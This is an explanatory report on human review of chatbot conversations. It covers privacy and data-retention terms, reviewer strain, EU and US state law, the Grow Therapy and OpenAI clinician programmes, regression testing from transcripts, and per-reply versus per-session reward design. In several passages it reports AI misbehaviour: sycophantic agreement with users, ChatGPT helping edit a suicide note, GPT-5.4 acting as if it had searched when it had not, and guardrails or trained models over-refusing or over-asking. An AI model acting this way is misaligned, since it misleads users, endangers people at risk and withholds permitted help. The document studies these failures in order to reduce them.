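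The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Software can find a phone number or an email address fairly easily, but recognising that "the only vet in our village" identifies someone is much harder.

Longer conversations are more likely to reveal identifying details about the user, even after redaction. If redaction catches 99% of these details, a single exchange containing two has a 2% chance of revealing at least one, while a session containing 20 has an 18% chance. Session-level review also exposes more of the conversation, so a team should use single exchanges where those are enough to judge the reply.

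Removing names also means that a contractor who comes across a user in trouble can't contact them, just as the statistics tutors couldn't. A service can solve this by giving each session a random code and letting only its safety team match codes to accounts. The contractor can then report the code without learning who the user is.

One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Privacy policies do tell users that people may read their chats, but someone who accepted the terms two years ago may not have that in mind when describing their marriage, and their spouse never agreed to any terms.

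### Consent, retention and opting out

The companies' terms differ in how long they keep conversations and in what a user can switch off. The table shows the published terms for personal accounts in late 2025. Terms for business accounts are usually stricter.

| Company | Use for training | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user turns it off | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons |
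| Anthropic | The user chooses, with the setting switched on when the choice appears | Up to five years if the user allows training. Otherwise up to 30 days after deletion. Up to two years if flagged for breaking the rules |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes, unless the user turns activity off | 18 months by default, or up to 72 hours with activity off. Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

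OpenAI and Anthropic can have staff read a conversation to investigate possible abuse even if the user has turned off the use of their chats for training. Google keeps the chats its reviewers have seen, separated from the user's account, even after the user deletes the originals.

At OpenAI, rating a single reply with a thumb up or down can also override a user's decision to opt out of training, and the whole conversation may then be used for training. A rating button could ask whether to send one reply or the entire chat, and a user annoyed about a recipe would probably send only that reply.

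### The strain on reviewers

The best-known harm to reviewers comes from the labelling work that preceded ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that OpenAI used outsourced workers in Kenya to label toxic text for a safety filter. Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health* reports that, by their own account, the workers read 150 to 250 disturbing passages a day, and that they suffered lasting emotional effects even though counsellors were reportedly available.

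Those labellers read separate passages, many of them very explicit. People who review conversations read fewer items but follow one person for longer, which may be easier or harder to bear. Someone who reads a suicidal user's messages and never learns what happened next carries a burden that the labellers mostly did not have.

Managers can limit how much disturbing material each reviewer sees. If 20% of flagged sessions are disturbing, a reviewer who reads 84 of them a day sees about 17 disturbing ones. If half the sessions come from the unflagged pool instead, where perhaps 2% are disturbing, the number falls to about nine. Urgent flags can't wait in a mixed queue, but staff can take turns on a separate urgent queue and spend other days on random samples. Telling reviewers how their cases ended, where the law allows it, would probably help too.

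### Whether companies should read more

Sophie Rottenberg, 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). She died in February 2025. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, found that ChatGPT had discussed those thoughts with Sophie and helped edit her suicide note. No one who could have helped knew what she had told ChatGPT, though a person reviewing the conversations might have.

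But people may confide in a chatbot because no person is listening. If they learn that strangers read their messages and may call their family, some will say less or move to a service that never checks. Reiley has made a narrower request, that OpenAI let researchers study the conversations of users who have died. Such research could improve the safeguards without anyone reading more chats from living users.

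Wider reading can deter people from writing openly, which can cancel its benefit. Suppose 1,000 people at risk write openly to a chatbot. Reviewers currently find 300 of them and would find 500 if they read more widely, and half of those they find get help. Wider reading would raise the number helped from 150 to 250 if everyone kept writing openly, but leave it at 150 if 40% stopped.

The chatbot's own advice also matters. Suppose it persuades a tenth of the people whom reviewers don't find to seek help. The present arrangement then helps 220 people and wider reading helps 300, so the gain disappears once 27% stop writing. If the chatbot tends to make people worse, less harm is done when they stop writing to it, and the case for wider reading is stronger.

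It is hard to measure what share of people would stop writing about suicidal thoughts if reviewers might read them, because those who keep quiet leave no transcript. Researchers can survey people, but what people say they would do in a crisis is weak evidence. A company could learn more by announcing a change in its review policy in one region first and comparing how often users there and elsewhere mention suicidal thoughts.

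Both sides also have to consider the harmless users whose conversations are read. In the staffing example, reviewers read about 110 harmless users' conversations for each person planning violence. Showing the reviewer only the flagged message would better protect these users' privacy, but without context a message can easily seem more or less dangerous than it is. A compromise is to show the flagged message and a few turns around it, and to let the reviewer open the rest after recording a reason.

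OpenAI's distinction between harm to others and self-harm is a reasonable starting point, because the colleague in the Friday-evening example never agreed to rely on the user's privacy settings. When an adult is at risk of self-harm, alerting a contact they named in advance respects their wishes better than sending the police unannounced. Reviewing existing flags sooner also seems a better first step than flagging more conversations, because it could help people the system has already identified.

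### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as grading students or sorting emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

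A general-purpose chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so Article 14 doesn't require anyone to read its conversations. Its provider must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to promptly inform the authorities if they become aware of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content.

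US states have concentrated on what the chatbot does when a user is at risk.

| State | Main duties |
|---|---|
| New York, since November 2025 | AI companions must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also remind users regularly that they are not human |
| California, since January 2026 | Companion chatbots need a published protocol on suicide and self-harm, with referral to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made |
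| Illinois, since August 2025 | AI may not conduct therapy with clients. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it helps to write |
| Utah, since May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must identify themselves as AI, and their suppliers face limits on selling or sharing what users write |

A company could comply with the New York and California rules without anyone reading conversations, because the chatbot itself can send users the required crisis referral. Only Illinois requires a person's approval, and that requirement applies to the treatment plan rather than to each reply.

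California's yearly count of referrals will also need careful reading. It will be high if a chatbot shows a hotline number whenever anyone mentions sadness, and low if the chatbot misses most suicidal users. The count doesn't show how many people were in danger or whether anyone reached them in time.

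## Turning reviewers' findings into fixes

Reviewers' findings help later users only if someone changes the system. Retraining the model is usually the slowest change, and many organisations can't do it because they rent their model from another company. They can make five other changes, listed from fastest to slowest.

| Fix | What changes | Review that usually supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|
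| Flag threshold | How sure a monitor must be before it pauses a chat or calls a person | Turn-level review of flagged replies for false alarms, and a random sample of unflagged sessions for misses |
| System prompt | The standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation | Turn-level review for wrong facts and tone, session-level review for habits such as acting on unchecked assumptions |
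| Memory | How much earlier conversation the model receives | Session-level review of long conversations and returning users |
| Routing | Which conversations go to another model or to a person | Live reviewers' takeovers, and session-level review of handoffs |
| Written policy | What the organisation counts as a good reply | Disagreements between reviewers, at either level |

A threshold is often a single number that a team can change in minutes. A policy takes longest to change because people have to agree on it and then update the prompt, the rubric and the reviewers' training to match.

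Changing the threshold for flagging a session can greatly change how much clinicians have to read. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited two random samples of 10,000 sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot. A model checked each session four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In the September 2025 sample, clinicians read the 276 sessions that the model had flagged at least once and the live safety classifier had missed, and they confirmed 45 (16%). In the December sample, the threshold was at least three flags, and clinicians read 68 sessions and confirmed 35 (51%).

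Stamatis and colleagues looked at the 318 September sessions with only one or two marks to see what the stricter threshold would have missed. None of these sessions had an at-risk user who went without crisis resources, which puts the true rate below about 0.9%. Four of the six authors work at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

Editing a system prompt is nearly as quick, but the effects are harder to predict. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that told the company's coding assistant to keep its final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm, and Anthropic released the change on 16 April 2026. Engineers then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

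A few weeks earlier, a memory change had introduced a bug. The software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept clearing it at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier choices and began to repeat itself. A reviewer who saw one of the later replies would have noticed only an odd decision, but one who read the whole session with timestamps could have seen that the trouble started after a long break.

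Routing helps when another model or a person would handle the conversation better. In 2025 OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations to safer models. The choice of model matters most in long conversations, since Nicholls and colleagues found that some models intervened more strongly as a delusional conversation went on, while others got worse.

Some findings can't become any of these fixes until someone settles the policy. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two trainee clinical psychologists define when a chatbot's reply must include crisis resources. In a pilot, the two agreed less on this check than on any other. One case showed that the rule left unclear whether "self-harm" covered people who injure themselves without wanting to die, which rewording the prompt could not have settled. One of the clinicians decided that it did, and that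 disordered eating did not count.

### The Grow Therapy deployment

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 therapists, offers the therapists' clients an AI coach to use between appointments. Scult and colleagues describe how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations with the coach over about ten months, or roughly 1,200 a day. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 14 full-time reviewers, so Grow relies on three layers of oversight instead.

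The first layer is the coach's design. Psychologists wrote its instructions, which forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis. Before each release, the company tests the coach on simulated clients. One of them, like the woman with the sedative, asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that their dose is rising. Other tests check that the coach doesn't raise the alarm over low-risk conversations.

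In the second layer, another model checks every client message for danger while the coach generates its reply. If the model flags a mild concern, the client gets a safety check-in and suggestions for support. If it flags a serious concern, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

The third layer is retrospective. An automated evaluator scores every conversation, and licensed psychologists and social workers read a sample weighted towards safety events, low scores and long conversations. The clinicians confirmed problems about four times as often in conversations the evaluator had flagged as lower quality as in unflagged ones.

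Scult and colleagues do not give the two rates behind that ratio. Clinicians might have judged 4% of flagged conversations and 1% of unflagged ones to be poor, in which case nearly all the flagged conversations they read were false alarms. The rates might also have been 80% and 20%, in which case one in five unflagged conversations was poor.

The clinicians' reading led to two fixes. One concerned clients who described symptoms of panic, which can look like an emergency because a person having a panic attack may write that their heart is racing and they feel they are about to die. Reviewers noticed that the safety system was interrupting these clients' conversations to send them to crisis resources they didn't need. They concluded that its thresholds were too sensitive to this kind of distress, and the team adjusted them. In a later evaluation, the system interrupted fewer conversations needlessly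 and was no less able to detect real danger.

How reassuring that is depends on how many real emergencies the evaluation included, which the paper doesn't report. If there were 20 and the system caught them all, it could still be missing about 14% of emergencies.

The other fix changed how the coach responded when clients complained about people in their lives. Reviewers saw the coach agreeing with these complaints instead of helping clients consider their own part in the conflict. The team found that the coach's memory contributed to the problem. The more of the conversation the coach received, the more it adopted the client's view of the other person. The team therefore let the coach see less of the earlier conversation, and its scores for avoiding sycophancy improved.

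A mock conversation in the paper shows why reviewers need the whole session to catch this. A client says a friend with bipolar disorder is mean to her. Over a few replies, the coach calls the friendship unhealthy and endorses ending it, without asking about the friend's side. The automated evaluator rated the coach's empathy as good but the conversation as unacceptable on sycophancy, effectiveness and respect for the limits of its role.

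Other research supports the diagnosis. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models two weeks of real conversation history from 38 users. The models tended to agree with users more when they had this history, most of all when it was given as a user profile. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that systems which extract and store memories made models more sycophantic than giving them the old chats did. It suggests summarising the history or including the assistant's side in what the system remembers. Either might reduce agreement without making the chatbot forget as much.

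Shortening a chatbot's memory can also remove facts it needs for safety. The woman with the sedative mentioned her prescribed dose in turn 2. If the chatbot kept only the last four turns, it would no longer have the dose when she asked for an early refill in turn 7. A team that shortens the general memory can still keep a short list of facts like the dose. OpenAI's safety summaries deal with the opposite problem from Grow's by adding memory of earlier danger. OpenAI asked mental health experts when to create these summaries, how much earlier context was relevant and how long the model should use it.

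The evidence that Grow's repairs worked is weak. Scult and colleagues give no figures for either improvement. They also report no control group, so other changes made at the time may explain part of the improvements. They report that 61.9% of conversations moved towards more positive or hopeful language, but they give no comparison figure. Three of the five authors are Grow employees, one advises the company and the fifth works with it on other research. The paper is better evidence of how clinicians' findings can reach the people who change the system than of how much the changes helped.

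### OpenAI's work with clinicians

OpenAI brought in far more clinicians to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 took part, from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. They wrote ideal replies to mental health prompts, analysed the model's replies, rated the safety of replies from different models, and advised on the general approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, which it used to train the model and measure its progress. The update went live on 3 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

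Psychiatrists and psychologists then compared more than 1,800 replies from the new and older models. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71 to 77% of cases. How far this exceeds chance depends on how many replies they called undesirable. If they called half undesirable, 74% agreement gives a kappa of 0.48. If they called only a fifth undesirable, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would be 0.19.

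OpenAI summarises the result as a 65 to 80% reduction in replies that fall short of its standard, but that range comes from only one of its three measures.

| Subject | Real traffic, compared with the August 2025 version of GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings of hard cases, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test of hard cases, old GPT-5 to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% fewer poor replies | 39% fewer | 27% to 92% acceptable |
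| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% to 91% acceptable |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% to 97% acceptable |

The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the headline figure, though they compared the new model with a different model and reviewed harder conversations. Their figure is more convincing because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's software recognising a poor reply. The estimate from real traffic also depends on finding the right conversations, and only about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably.

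A reply counts as "poor" here if it falls short of OpenAI's guide in any way, so the reduction could include many minor lapses as well as dangerous ones. OpenAI also retrained the model, expanded access to crisis lines, rerouted conversations and added reminders to take breaks. An organisation that can make only the last three changes can't tell from these figures how much they would achieve without the retraining.

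### From a transcript to a regression test

When a reviewer finds a fault, the team can turn the session into a regression test and rerun it after every change to check that the fault has not come back. hamel.dev advises trying the simplest version of the test first. If a shopping chatbot gives the wrong return policy in its fourth reply, a tester can ask about the policy in a new chat. If the answer is still wrong, the earlier conversation probably wasn't the cause, and a one-message test is enough.

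When the conversation does matter, the tester can cut the transcript just before the first wrong reply and have the chatbot write that reply again:

1. Copy everything up to and including the user's last message before the wrong reply.
2. Restore what the chatbot had at that point, such as search results and notes from earlier chats, and replace personal details with invented ones.
3. Turn the reviewer's better reply into a condition for passing.
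4. Generate the reply several times and count the passes.

For the phone customer with the roaming charge, the conversation is cut just before the third reply, in which the chatbot changed her plan. The chatbot then writes a new reply, which passes if the chatbot looks at her bill before changing anything. One attempt is not enough, because a fault that appears in 30% of attempts will be missed 70% of the time with one attempt, but only 3% of the time with ten.

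The tester has to keep the whole conversation up to the cut. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) found that replaying only the user's last message measures a different task. Even when the model received a compressed version of the earlier conversation, it behaved materially differently than with the full one in 30.8% of cases.

If no single turn caused the problem, as in the sedative conversation, the tester can cut the conversation off at several points. The tester could give the chatbot the conversation up to the user's message in turn 3, turn 4 or turn 6, and record the earliest cutoff at which it asks what her doctor said about the extra tablets.

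The alternative is to test the whole conversation, with another model playing the user. The tester gives this simulated user a goal and some facts, such as an unusually high bill and no recent trips abroad. When the conversation ends, the tester checks whether the charge is gone.

### Why the next reply can pass and the conversation fail

Suppose the repaired phone chatbot passes the test of its next reply by offering to check the bill. In the simulated conversation, the customer says she is in a hurry and just wants the cheaper plan. The chatbot then skips the check, and the charge stays on her bill. The test of the next reply couldn't reveal this failure because it ended before she could object.

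Giving in like this seems common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people wanted advice about their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. Users may push back more on subjects where Claude is weaker anyway, so the pressure may not explain the whole difference.

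Small risks also add up over a conversation. A chatbot that handles each turn correctly 95% of the time will usually pass a one-reply test. But if mistakes are independent and any mistake ruins the session, it will succeed in only about 66% of eight-turn sessions.

The opposite result is also possible, because a cut transcript contains an older chatbot's replies and the new one has to continue from them. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was apparently much better at avoiding sycophancy than at correcting it. In whole simulated conversations, it scored at least 70% lower for sycophancy than an earlier model, Opus 4.1. But when Anthropic gave it old conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, it changed course appropriately in only 10% of them.

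In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much inherited replies affect a role-playing chatbot's later ones. They took five real conversations and rewrote the chatbot's side in a better and a worse style, leaving the user's messages and the events unchanged. Four models then continued both versions. Their replies averaged 4.64 out of 5 after the better history and 4.30 after the worse one. The gap was 0.57 for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 0.10 for GPT-5.1, so a comparison of two models can depend on whose old transcripts the tester uses.

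Testing the next reply is still useful, especially on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut conversations at a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and estimated how often that model would misbehave after release. The rate of some kind of forbidden content later changed substantially in 13 cases, and they had predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct in seven.

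Williams and colleagues' largest error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate of how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. They trace most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, which is why step 2 above matters. Early experiments with more than one new turn did not noticeably improve their predictions. But the team was predicting how often single replies would be bad, so its results don't show how many whole conversations would fail.

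Simulated users also have faults. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that 33.3% of users' messages in real conversations only repeat something the user has already said, compared with 35.8 to 57.4% when ordinary chat models played the user. More repetition makes the assistant's task easier. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that assistants performed worse with UserLM-8b, a model trained to write like a user, than with GPT-4o in that role. Part of that drop may not be the assistants' fault, since the 2026 paper found that UserLM-8b had revealed only 68% of what its simulated user wanted by the end of a conversation.

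Testing on cut transcripts takes fewer replies than simulation, so it makes sense to run that test after every change and the simulation before each release. Running 200 cut transcripts ten times each takes 2,000 replies. Simulating the same 200 cases ten times each as eight-turn conversations takes 16,000, plus the simulated users' messages.

### Checking that a fix worked

Regression tests show whether old faults have returned, but a fix written while looking at 40 failed sessions will probably pass tests made from those 40. The team should set aside some failed sessions before starting, to use only for checking the result. It also needs to test the fix on sessions that went well, because a fix can break them. A client of hamel.dev compared this to whack-a-mole, in which fixing one thing makes others worse.

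The policy change by Lyu and colleagues shows how differently a fix can perform on held-out cases. Their guardrail has a model answer questions about a chat, then applies fixed rules to the answers. After the clinicians made their decisions, the team revised the rules and reworded the questions. On the cases the clinicians had labelled, false crisis signals fell from 72% to 40%, but the guardrail also caught fewer real ones. On 500 held-out prompts, which were borderline but mostly harmless, the share of replies it blocked rose from 6% to 16%.

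The researchers found the cause by testing the two changes separately. Applying the old rules to the new answers produced 74 of the 80 blocks, so most of the increase came from the rewording. In 56 cases the model could no longer decide whether the user was in acute distress, and the guardrail treated that uncertainty as a crisis. A team that changes a policy and a prompt together should test each one alone.

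The next step is a staged rollout, in which a small share of users get the fix while the rest keep the old version. Grow does this with new versions of its coach's instructions, comparing quality scores, safety and clients' progress. The comparison group matters because failure rates also change for other reasons. If the failure rate falls from 8% to 5% with the fix and from 8% to 6% without it, the fix accounts for one percentage point of the drop rather than three. The team should assign versions by user rather than by session, because otherwise a returning user may bring memories from one version into the other.

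To show that a fix has halved a 5% failure rate, reviewers would need to read about 900 sessions with the fix and 900 without it. An automated evaluator can do much of this reading if nobody changes its rubric during the comparison. Williams and colleagues chose their scoring method in advance and kept it after release. Grow keeps refining its evaluator's criteria, which may make its scores from before and after a fix harder to compare.

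Releasing one change at a time also helps. Anthropic made a third change to its coding assistant that spring, reducing how long it reasoned by default. The three changes affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic has since promised to test every system prompt change more broadly, and to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable, with a waiting period.

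Every fix can cause the opposite error, and the team has to look for that error in sessions other than the ones that prompted the fix.

| Fix | Opposite error | Sessions to read |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer pauses for panic | The monitor misses a real crisis | Those just below the new threshold |
| Shorter memory | The chatbot forgets something important, such as a dose | Long ones in which an early message matters later |
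| More disagreement with users | The chatbot argues with users who are right | Those in which the user corrected the chatbot |
| More handovers to people | Users wait for help they didn't need | Handovers that staff closed within a minute or two |
| Stricter policy | The chatbot refuses harmless requests | A random sample on the same subject |

Haiku 4.5 changed course in 37% of the old sycophantic conversations, the best result of Anthropic's three models, because its training had emphasised pushing back. In testing, users sometimes found this pushback excessive. Anthropic reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5, which probably explains much of that model's lower rate of 10%.

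A team should decide before the rollout how much of the opposite error it will accept. Suppose a new threshold prevents 400 needless pauses a month, and the team counts a missed crisis as being as harmful as 200 needless pauses. The change is then worth keeping if it causes one extra miss a month, but not if it causes three. A small rollout may be too short to reveal even three extra misses, so the team should also test the new threshold on past crises before any user gets it.

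## Training a model on reply labels and session labels

Organisations that can retrain their model can also use reviewers' judgements as training data. A model trained on labels for single replies learns to write replies that look good to the person rating them. Training on session labels instead favours replies that lead to a good outcome, but it takes many more conversations because each score covers every turn in a session.

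### From a judgement to training data

A reviewer of the conversation about the roaming charge can produce three kinds of label.

| What the reviewer does | Training data | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the third reply | An example to imitate | The reviewer's version becomes more likely |
| Chooses between two drafts of the third reply | A preference pair | The chosen draft becomes more likely than the other |
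| Fails the whole session | A score of 0 for every turn | Every reply in the session becomes less likely |

To use the rewritten reply, a developer pairs it with the conversation up to the customer's last message. Training then raises the average value of

log π(y | x)

where x is the conversation so far, y is the reviewer's reply, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y after x. The model learns to imitate the reviewer, including any mistakes.

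In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) treat each edit a user makes to a draft as an example to imitate, as a preference for the edited version over the draft, and as a penalty that grows with the amount of editing. If the user only partly fixed the draft, imitating the edit teaches the model a mediocre reply, but the preference is still correct. In tests with simulated users, the best approach was to train several models on these labels and then favour whichever needed the least editing.

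Misra and colleagues also point out that a person writes one of the replies in an edit pair, whereas the model writes both in an ordinary preference pair. Training on edit pairs could therefore teach a model to recognise human style rather than a better answer.

Preference pairs often train a reward model, which learns from people's judgements to score outputs. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the scores to people's choices:

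P(reply A preferred to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Here r(x, A) is the score of reply A after conversation x. If people choose A 75% of the time, its score should be about 1.1 higher than B's. For two sessions, S and T, the formula is the same, but each score R covers a whole conversation:

P(session S preferred to session T) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(S) − R(T)))

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot's model then produces new replies or sessions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It tries to maximise one of these averages, where E means the average over what the model produces:

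expected reward per reply = E[r(x, y)]

expected reward per session = E[R(S)]

When the reward is per reply, nothing the user writes afterwards affects the score, but with a per-session reward, an early reply can get a high score because of what it made possible later in the session.

### When a useful question gets a low rating

Suppose a customer complains about a high bill. Reviewers rate an immediate answer about cheaper plans at 0.7 and a question about what has changed at 0.4. But 50% of sessions succeed after the immediate answer and 90% after the question. If the model asks the question in a share q of conversations, its average reward depends on whether it is trained on reply labels or session labels.

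| Label | Answer | Question | Average reward | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply rating | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 − 0.3q | Never ask |
| Session outcome | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.4q | Always ask |

Preference labels lead to the same split. People who compare the two replies by these ratings choose the answer. Suppose other people compare a finished session with the answer to one with the question, prefer success to failure, and toss a coin when both succeed or both fail. They choose the session with the question 70% of the time. In 45% of comparisons only that session succeeded, and coin tosses add the other 25%. In the Bradley-Terry model, that puts the question's score about 0.85 above the answer's.

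Adding up the reply ratings in each session doesn't solve the problem. If the answer that follows the question gets 0.8, the session totals 1.2, which is higher than the immediate answer's 0.7. But a chatbot that asked three pointless questions before the same answer would get 2.0. Averaging the ratings removes the incentive to keep talking, but it gives the session with the useful question only 0.6, so the immediate answer again scores higher.

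A weighted mix of reply rating and session outcome favours the question as long as the reply rating has less than 57% of the weight. But the model should not learn to ask every time, because some customers' requests are already clear. To learn when to ask, it needs clear requests in its training data and a small penalty for wasting the user's time.

### Working out which turn earned the score

A session score doesn't show which turns caused the outcome. Working that out is called credit assignment, and the simplest method is to give every turn the same credit. GRPO, a widely used training method, runs several sessions from the same starting point and compares each score with the group's:

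A = (session score − group average) / group standard deviation

If three of four sessions succeed, every reply in the successful sessions gets about +0.58 and every reply in the failed one gets −1.73, even a reply that correctly looked up the customer's account. If all four succeed or all four fail, every reply gets zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Let g₁ be the change to the model that would make the first reply more likely, g₂ the same for the second reply, and so on up to the last turn, n. The two kinds of training then update the model as follows:

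session-level update = A × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

turn-level update = A₁g₁ + A₂g₂ + … + Aₙgₙ

In the turn-level version, A₁ measures how much the first reply changed the expected outcome, so a greeting that made no difference gets zero credit. In the session-level version, the greeting gets the same credit as the decisive reply, and the effect of that credit cancels out only over many sessions.

In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) calculate how much noise this adds. The signal-to-noise advantage of turn-level training is proportional to 1/√ρ, where ρ is the share of turns that affect the outcome. If that share falls from 40% to 10%, the advantage doubles. Because noise shrinks with the square root of the number of sessions, session-level training then needs about four times as many extra sessions as before to match turn-level training. In a simple simulated task, the formula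 explained 99.9% of the variation in the advantage.

That is the best case for turn-level training, because it assumes that a second model estimates the value of each turn perfectly. Pernot and Retault find that when most turns matter, session scores can work about as well without the second model. Blaming each turn equally also seems fair in the conversation about the sedative, where the chatbot went turn after turn without asking a question it should have asked.

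The number of sessions needed also depends on the size of a reply's effect. If a better reply raises the success rate from 50% to 90%, about 20 sessions with each version are enough to detect the difference most of the time. If it raises the rate from 50% to 55%, a team needs about 1,560 sessions with each version.

Research on reasoning and search shows that equal credit can reward unhelpful steps and penalize helpful ones. *ForkGRPO* (2026) found that about 1 to 5% of the segments in successful answers had lowered the chance of success. Equal credit would have rewarded these segments. It would also have penalized helpful segments in failed answers, which were more common. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) describes agents that answer correctly without finding any supporting evidence. A reward based only on the outcome gives these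 answers full credit.

Rewarding each step can fix such errors when someone can check the step on its own, as in a calculation. A clarifying question is harder to check this way because its value depends on the user's reply.

### Judging a reply by what follows

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) made this argument for comparing whole conversations. They trained small models to teach a simulated student who had a preferred way of learning. Some models learned from comparisons of two possible next replies, and others from comparisons of two complete lessons. Although the title refers to human feedback, Google's Gemini supplied the preferences.

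When the training methods were similar, Gemini rated the model trained on labels for complete lessons above the one trained on reply labels in 54.8% of comparisons at the smaller of two model sizes and 82% at the larger. A new algorithm that compared the model's latest lessons with one another, instead of scoring them separately, raised the figure at the smaller size to 72.3%.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give each reply its own score based on where it leads. They take a conversation and a possible reply, have another model play the user for the next few turns, and score the result. Repeating this several times gives an average:

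reward for a reply = E[R(conversation so far + reply + simulated future)]

R combines success at the task with a judge model's rating of the interaction, then subtracts a penalty for length. If only success counted, the immediate answer in the high-bill example would get 0.5 and the question would get 0.9. The label for a single reply therefore contains information about the session.

In one of their test cases, which closely resembles that example, a user asked for code to split a text file into words. One reply gave code immediately but made several assumptions, such as that the user wanted common words removed. Another reply asked what the user wanted. A judge of helpfulness preferred the immediate code, but the clarifying question scored much higher when the score included two or three simulated turns.

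The researchers trained a small Llama model on writing, coding and maths tasks. Its maths accuracy rose from 11.0% to 16.5%, compared with 12.5% when they instructed the original model to ask questions. They also had 201 people write a document with one of the three versions. People were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model than with the original, and spent 10.4% less time.

The trained model also asked for clarification too often. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of clear ones directly, down from 90%. If asking needlessly is as bad as failing to ask when a question is ambiguous, the training helps only when more than a third of users' questions are ambiguous. A team can estimate that share from a random sample of its own sessions before training a model this way.

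### Using the user's next message

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, avoid simulating extra futures by using the user's next message. If the user confirms something or supplies information that the chatbot asked for, the preceding reply gets +1. If the user objects, asks for clarification or changes the goal, it gets −1. Vague reactions get 0. After comparing these marks across sessions at the same turn, they add them to the session's credit:

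credit for a reply = session credit + 0.5 × reaction credit

A clarifying question that gets a useful answer therefore earns credit even if a later mistake ruins the session. The session's outcome still has to count. The phone customer happily picked a cheaper plan, so training on her reactions alone would have rewarded replies that solved the wrong problem.

Zhao and colleagues trained models of two sizes on simulated customer service and tested them in nine settings, including airlines, shops and phone support. The average success rate was 40.6% for the smaller model and 52.7% for the larger one, compared with 34.7% and 42.5% when the models were trained on outcomes alone. They then altered the reaction marks in one run of the smaller model.

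| Reaction marks | Average success |
|---|---|
| None, outcome only | 34.7% |
| Applied to the reply just before | 39.4% |
| Shifted by one turn | 33.9% |
| Random | 32.7% |
| Reversed | 15.1% |

The gain appeared only when each reaction counted towards the right reply. Most of it came from phone support, where users carry out steps on their own device and report whether they worked. Gains were smaller or absent in most other settings, and the larger model got worse at some retail tasks. An airline customer's reaction is much less useful if they can't tell whether the agent applied the right policy.

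The users were simulated, and the simulator privately labelled each of its own reactions. Real users don't label their reactions, so a service would need a model or a reviewer to interpret their messages. A user may also change their mind for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

### Credit for progress that comes later

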